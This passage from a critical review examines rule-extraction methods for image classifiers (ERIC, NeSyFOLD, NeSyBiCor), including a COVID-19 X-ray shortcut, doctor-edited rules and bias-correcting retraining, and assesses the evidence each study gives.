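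Elite BackProp trained the networks, and ERIC extracted rules with at most three literals from the last convolutional layer. Over five runs, the COVID-19 rules had an average accuracy of 98.6%, the same as the networks, and a fidelity of 99.7%.

To find out what each filter detected, they made a combined heat map, which they call a kernel fingerprint:

1. Find the ten training images on which the filter has the largest L1 norm.
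2. Combine the filter's ten feature maps into one and rescale it.
3. Enlarge the result to the size of an X-ray and colour the areas above 0.5 red.

This works only because all the X-rays show the chest from the front, with the heart and lungs in roughly the same places. With ordinary photographs, the combined map would usually be a blur. Ngan and colleagues then grouped the heat maps by similarity. Four groups matched parts of the chest, such as the area around the heart. For pleural effusion, 66% of the heat maps fell into a fifth group with no clear location, which they labelled "redundant".

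A heat map shows where a filter responds but not what it responds to. Ngan and colleagues therefore also plotted each filter's norm for every training image and compared the images at the two extremes. One rule from the pleural effusion task was

healthy ← DH ∧ ¬IB ∧ ¬N

The letters are arbitrary names for filters. The plots suggest that DH is active when the edges of the lungs are clear, IB when there is haze beside the heart, and N when there is whiteness in the lower left lung. The rule makes medical sense, because fluid around the lungs appears as white or hazy areas.

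A rule for COVID-19 was harder to justify:

COVID-19 ← ¬MC ∧ NY ∧ ¬ET

NY responds to haze around the lower spine, and ET responds to clear lung edges. MC's norm was high for sharp images with a black background and low for greyer ones. This difference has nothing to do with anatomy, but it separated the healthy images from the COVID-19 images. An active MC alone was enough for the rules to classify an image as healthy.

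Heat maps alone would probably have missed this, because greyness affects the whole image and MC's heat map was in the redundant group. Studying the network's errors would not have helped much either, because greyness usually gave the right answer on validation images from the same two collections. The rules narrowed the search from 512 filters to a handful, and the plot of norms then showed what MC responded to. However, comparing the brightness and contrast of the two collections might have revealed the problem without any rules. Researchers have also found similar faults by other methods. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) cites networks that could identify which hospital had produced an X-ray, and COVID-19 detectors that relied on cues unrelated to lung disease.

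It is less clear how much the network depended on MC. The accuracy of the COVID-19 networks barely changed when Ngan and colleagues silenced the redundant group, which included MC. Other filters may have carried the same information, since a filter for haze could also respond to a grey image. Ngan and colleagues recommended correcting the reliance on greyness but did not try to. They also did not test the networks on COVID-19 and healthy X-rays from the same hospital, which would have shown how well the networks worked without the shortcut.

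### A doctor edits the rules

Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) followed up with *From explanation to intervention*, for which they built an interface that lets a doctor replace the filters in a rule set and see how the results change. They again used the pleural effusion images from CheXpert.

A separate model, trained to locate nine parts of the chest, provided the names for the filters. A filter was named after a part if its active area overlapped that part with an intersection over union above 0.5 on more than 70% of the images. Only about 19% of the filters got a name.

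The original rules used five filters. One responded to the upper mediastinum (the middle of the chest above the heart), one to the outline of the heart, and two to the right collarbone. The fifth matched no body part. An experienced medical professional judged the last three irrelevant, since fluid usually collects low in the chest. The edited rules replaced them with filters for the left and right hilar regions, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs.

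In the table, sensitivity is the share of effusion cases that the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of healthy images that it classifies as healthy:

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 95.0% | 97.5% | – |
| Original rules | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Edited rules | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Edited rules with a different heart filter | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
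| Rules using only filters that match no part | 48.5% | 64.0% | not reported |

The edit barely changed the rules' performance, but these results were probably measured on the training images. A sensitivity of 93.0% equals 186 of the 200 training images and is impossible with 40 validation images per class. If the results do come from the training images, the edited rules classified only one more healthy image correctly than the original rules did, and the table does not show how they would perform on new patients.

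The edit also left the network unchanged. If a hospital used the edited rules to make diagnoses, the collarbone filters would no longer affect the diagnoses. If it kept using the network, the edited rules would only provide a more acceptable but slightly less faithful explanation of the same behaviour.

Ngan and colleagues also silenced groups of filters inside the network, whose accuracy with all filters was 96.2%:

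| Filters left active | Network accuracy |
|---|---|
| All filters that match a part of the chest (19%) | 94.3% |
| All other filters (81%) | 93.0% |
| Heart, upper mediastinum and both hilar regions | 92.0% |
| Both collarbones and both costophrenic angles | 54.8% |

The named filters are more informative than an equal number of the others, which reached only about 78% when selected at random. But the network can still diagnose most cases without any filter that the doctor would recognise, so removing unexplained filters from the rules doesn't show that the network will reliably ignore them.

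The last row is surprising because the 2022 study describes blunting of the costophrenic angles, the lower outer corners of the lungs, as a frequent sign of pleural effusion. The network may have made little use of this sign, or the naming procedure may have missed filters that detect it, because these areas are small and the model had trouble locating them.

For individual X-rays, the rules gave more detail than two common heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Both heat maps highlighted the centre of the chest whether or not the network predicted effusion. The rules also showed whether each area counted as clear or obscured. In one healthy image that the rules misclassified, whiteness where the windpipe divides had made the upper mediastinum filter inactive, and the left hilar filter was inactive too. A radiologist can check both areas.

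Unlike the heat maps, the rules also drew attention to the collarbone filters. But a filter's presence in a rule doesn't prove that the network needs it. In each test, Ngan and colleagues silenced the unnamed filters and the filters for one part of the chest. Accuracy fell by at least 4.5 percentage points for only four parts, which did not include the collarbones.

### Retraining the network against its own rules

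Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, change the network itself. Their method, NeSyBiCor, starts with labelled rules from NeSyFOLD. In one rule set for desert roads and streets, a rule predicts a desert road when the sky is visible. A user can mark "sky" as an undesired concept for desert roads, and "ground" and "sand" as desired ones. The method then works as follows:

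1. Find the filters that have "sky" in their names and count in favour of a desert road.
2. For each of these filters, take the ten training images that activate it most, write each feature map as a list of numbers, and average the ten lists.
3. Average the results for all these filters to get one vector for "sky".
4. Repeat for the other concepts. A concept with no filter in the rules gets no vector.
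5. Retrain the network for 50 epochs with its usual loss plus a penalty for similarity to undesired concepts and a reward for similarity to desired ones.
6. Every five epochs, extract new rules, recompute the vectors and average them with the old ones.

The last step is necessary because a network that stops detecting blue sky may start detecting clouds instead.

Padalkar and colleagues define the extra loss as

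L = Σ_i Σ_j [λ_B Σ_b cos(r_ij, r_b) − λ_G Σ_g cos(r_ij, r_g)]

where r_ij is the feature map of filter j for image i, written as a list. The vectors r_b belong to the undesired concepts and r_g to the desired ones. The weights are λ_B = 0.05 and λ_G = 0.001. If a filter's map has a similarity of 0.8 to "sky" and 0.3 to "ground", it adds 0.05 × 0.8 − 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0397 to the loss. Avoiding an undesired concept therefore counts 50 times as much as learning a desired one.

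Cosine similarity compares where two maps are active, not what they respond to. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, so the loss probably penalises any filter active there, including one that detects mountain peaks. It would penalise a filter less for responding to sky in an unusual position.

Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on six sets of scenes, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. They chose the undesired concepts by hand, such as walls and floors for bathrooms or sky and trees for highways. In each cell, the first number is from before retraining and the second from after. Accuracy is that of the rules, and the last column gives the share of classified training images for which the rules used an undesired concept:

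| Scenes | Accuracy | Fidelity | Rule-set size | Undesired concept used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 0.86 → 0.78 | 0.87 → 0.74 | 41 → 11 | 66% → 47% |
| Desert, forest, street | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.86 | 23 → 9 | 36% → 1% |
| Desert, driveway, highway | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.82 → 0.78 | 51 → 24 | 67% → 29% |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 23 → 6 | 11% → 0% |
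| Desert, street | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 10 → 4 | 46% → 0% |
| Desert, highway | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.77 | 27 → 6 | 46% → 36% |
| Mean | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.83 | 29 → 10 | 45% → 19% |

The rules became about a third as long and lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on average. The undesired concepts almost disappeared from three rule sets but remained common in the other three. Padalkar and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may fall sharply if a user rejects a concept that the network needs, such as beds for recognising bedrooms.

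### Checking that the bias has gone

Padalkar and colleagues checked the correction by running NeSyFOLD on the retrained network and counting how often the new rules used undesired concepts. The count shows that the rules changed, but it is weak evidence that the network stopped using the sky. Fidelity fell on all six sets, so the new rules describe the network less well than the old ones. On deserts and highways, the rules' predictions differ from the network's on 23% of the test images, compared with 9% before. The network could still rely on sky through filters that don't appear in the rules.

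The check also depends on NeSyFOLD's labels, which can be wrong. A filter might still respond to the horizon after retraining but be labelled "ground", and this would count as a success. The comparison doesn't include a network retrained for another 50 epochs without the extra loss, so it's unclear how much of the change the loss caused.

The correction was meant to help the network classify photographs from other sources, but Padalkar and colleagues took their test images from the same collection as the training images. They suggest that a loss of accuracy on these images could mean a gain on photographs from other sources, but they did not test this. A simple test would be to cover the sky in photographs of desert roads and compare how often this changes the network's answer before and after retraining.

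Work on other kinds of correction has used more direct tests. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) adds artificial patterns to images of one class, so that the network learns to rely on them. After correction, it reports similar accuracy on images with and without the patterns. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) removes concepts that an expert rejects, retrains the model and measures accuracy on the group of images where the model performs worst. This method did better than ordinary retraining on data sets with known misleading cues. Both tests measure the model's behaviour, so they don't depend on whether an extracted rule set is faithful or its labels are correct.

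It is also unclear whether the rules for scenes revealed a fault. Sky is a questionable reason to predict a desert road, but Padalkar and colleagues do not show that relying on it caused any mistakes. A heat map could also have highlighted the sky in individual photographs, but the rules showed how many predictions depended on it and identified the filters to retrain.

### Rules about errors and backgrounds

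Rules can also describe a network's mistakes without referring to its filters. In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera look for slices (groups of images that share certain attributes) on which a network often fails. They first describe the contents of each image in logical statements. A rule-learning program then searches for rules that cover the misclassified images but not the others. One of the programs they tried, FOLD-R++, is a predecessor of the algorithm in NeSyFOLD.

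To test the method, Collevati and colleagues created the faults themselves. For example, they made utility bikes rare in a training set of computer-generated vehicle images, so that a network might confuse them with mountain bikes. The method found the slices they had created, and further training on images chosen using the rules reduced misclassifications considerably. This kind of error analysis can find faults without extracting anything from the network's layers, but it depends on the network making mistakes, so it would probably miss a shortcut like the greyness of the COVID-19 images, which led to the right answer on nearly all the available images.

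Dalal and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite kind of fault, where a network is right for the wrong reason. Earlier work had shown that networks trained on farm images could often classify small patches that were mostly background. Dalal and colleagues used five of these data sets and four network architectures to investigate what hidden neurons responded to in such patches. They measured properties such as texture and edges, then searched for logical expressions that described the patches on which a neuron was active. Statistical tests on held-out images confirmed 13,164 of 48,013 links between neurons and properties, or 27.4%. The average confirmation rate was 40.2% in the middle layers but 12.0% in the deep layers, from which ERIC and NeSyFOLD usually take their literals.

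The rate of confirmed links did not reflect how serious the fault was. It was lowest, at 19.2%, for images of cassava plants, where the networks depended heavily on background, and highest, at 40.5%, for sugarcane, where the dependence was moderate. Classifying the background patches had already revealed the shortcut, and the expressions added only a description of what some neurons responded to. The expressions don't show whether the network used those neurons to choose a class. Dalal and colleagues did not try to correct the networks.
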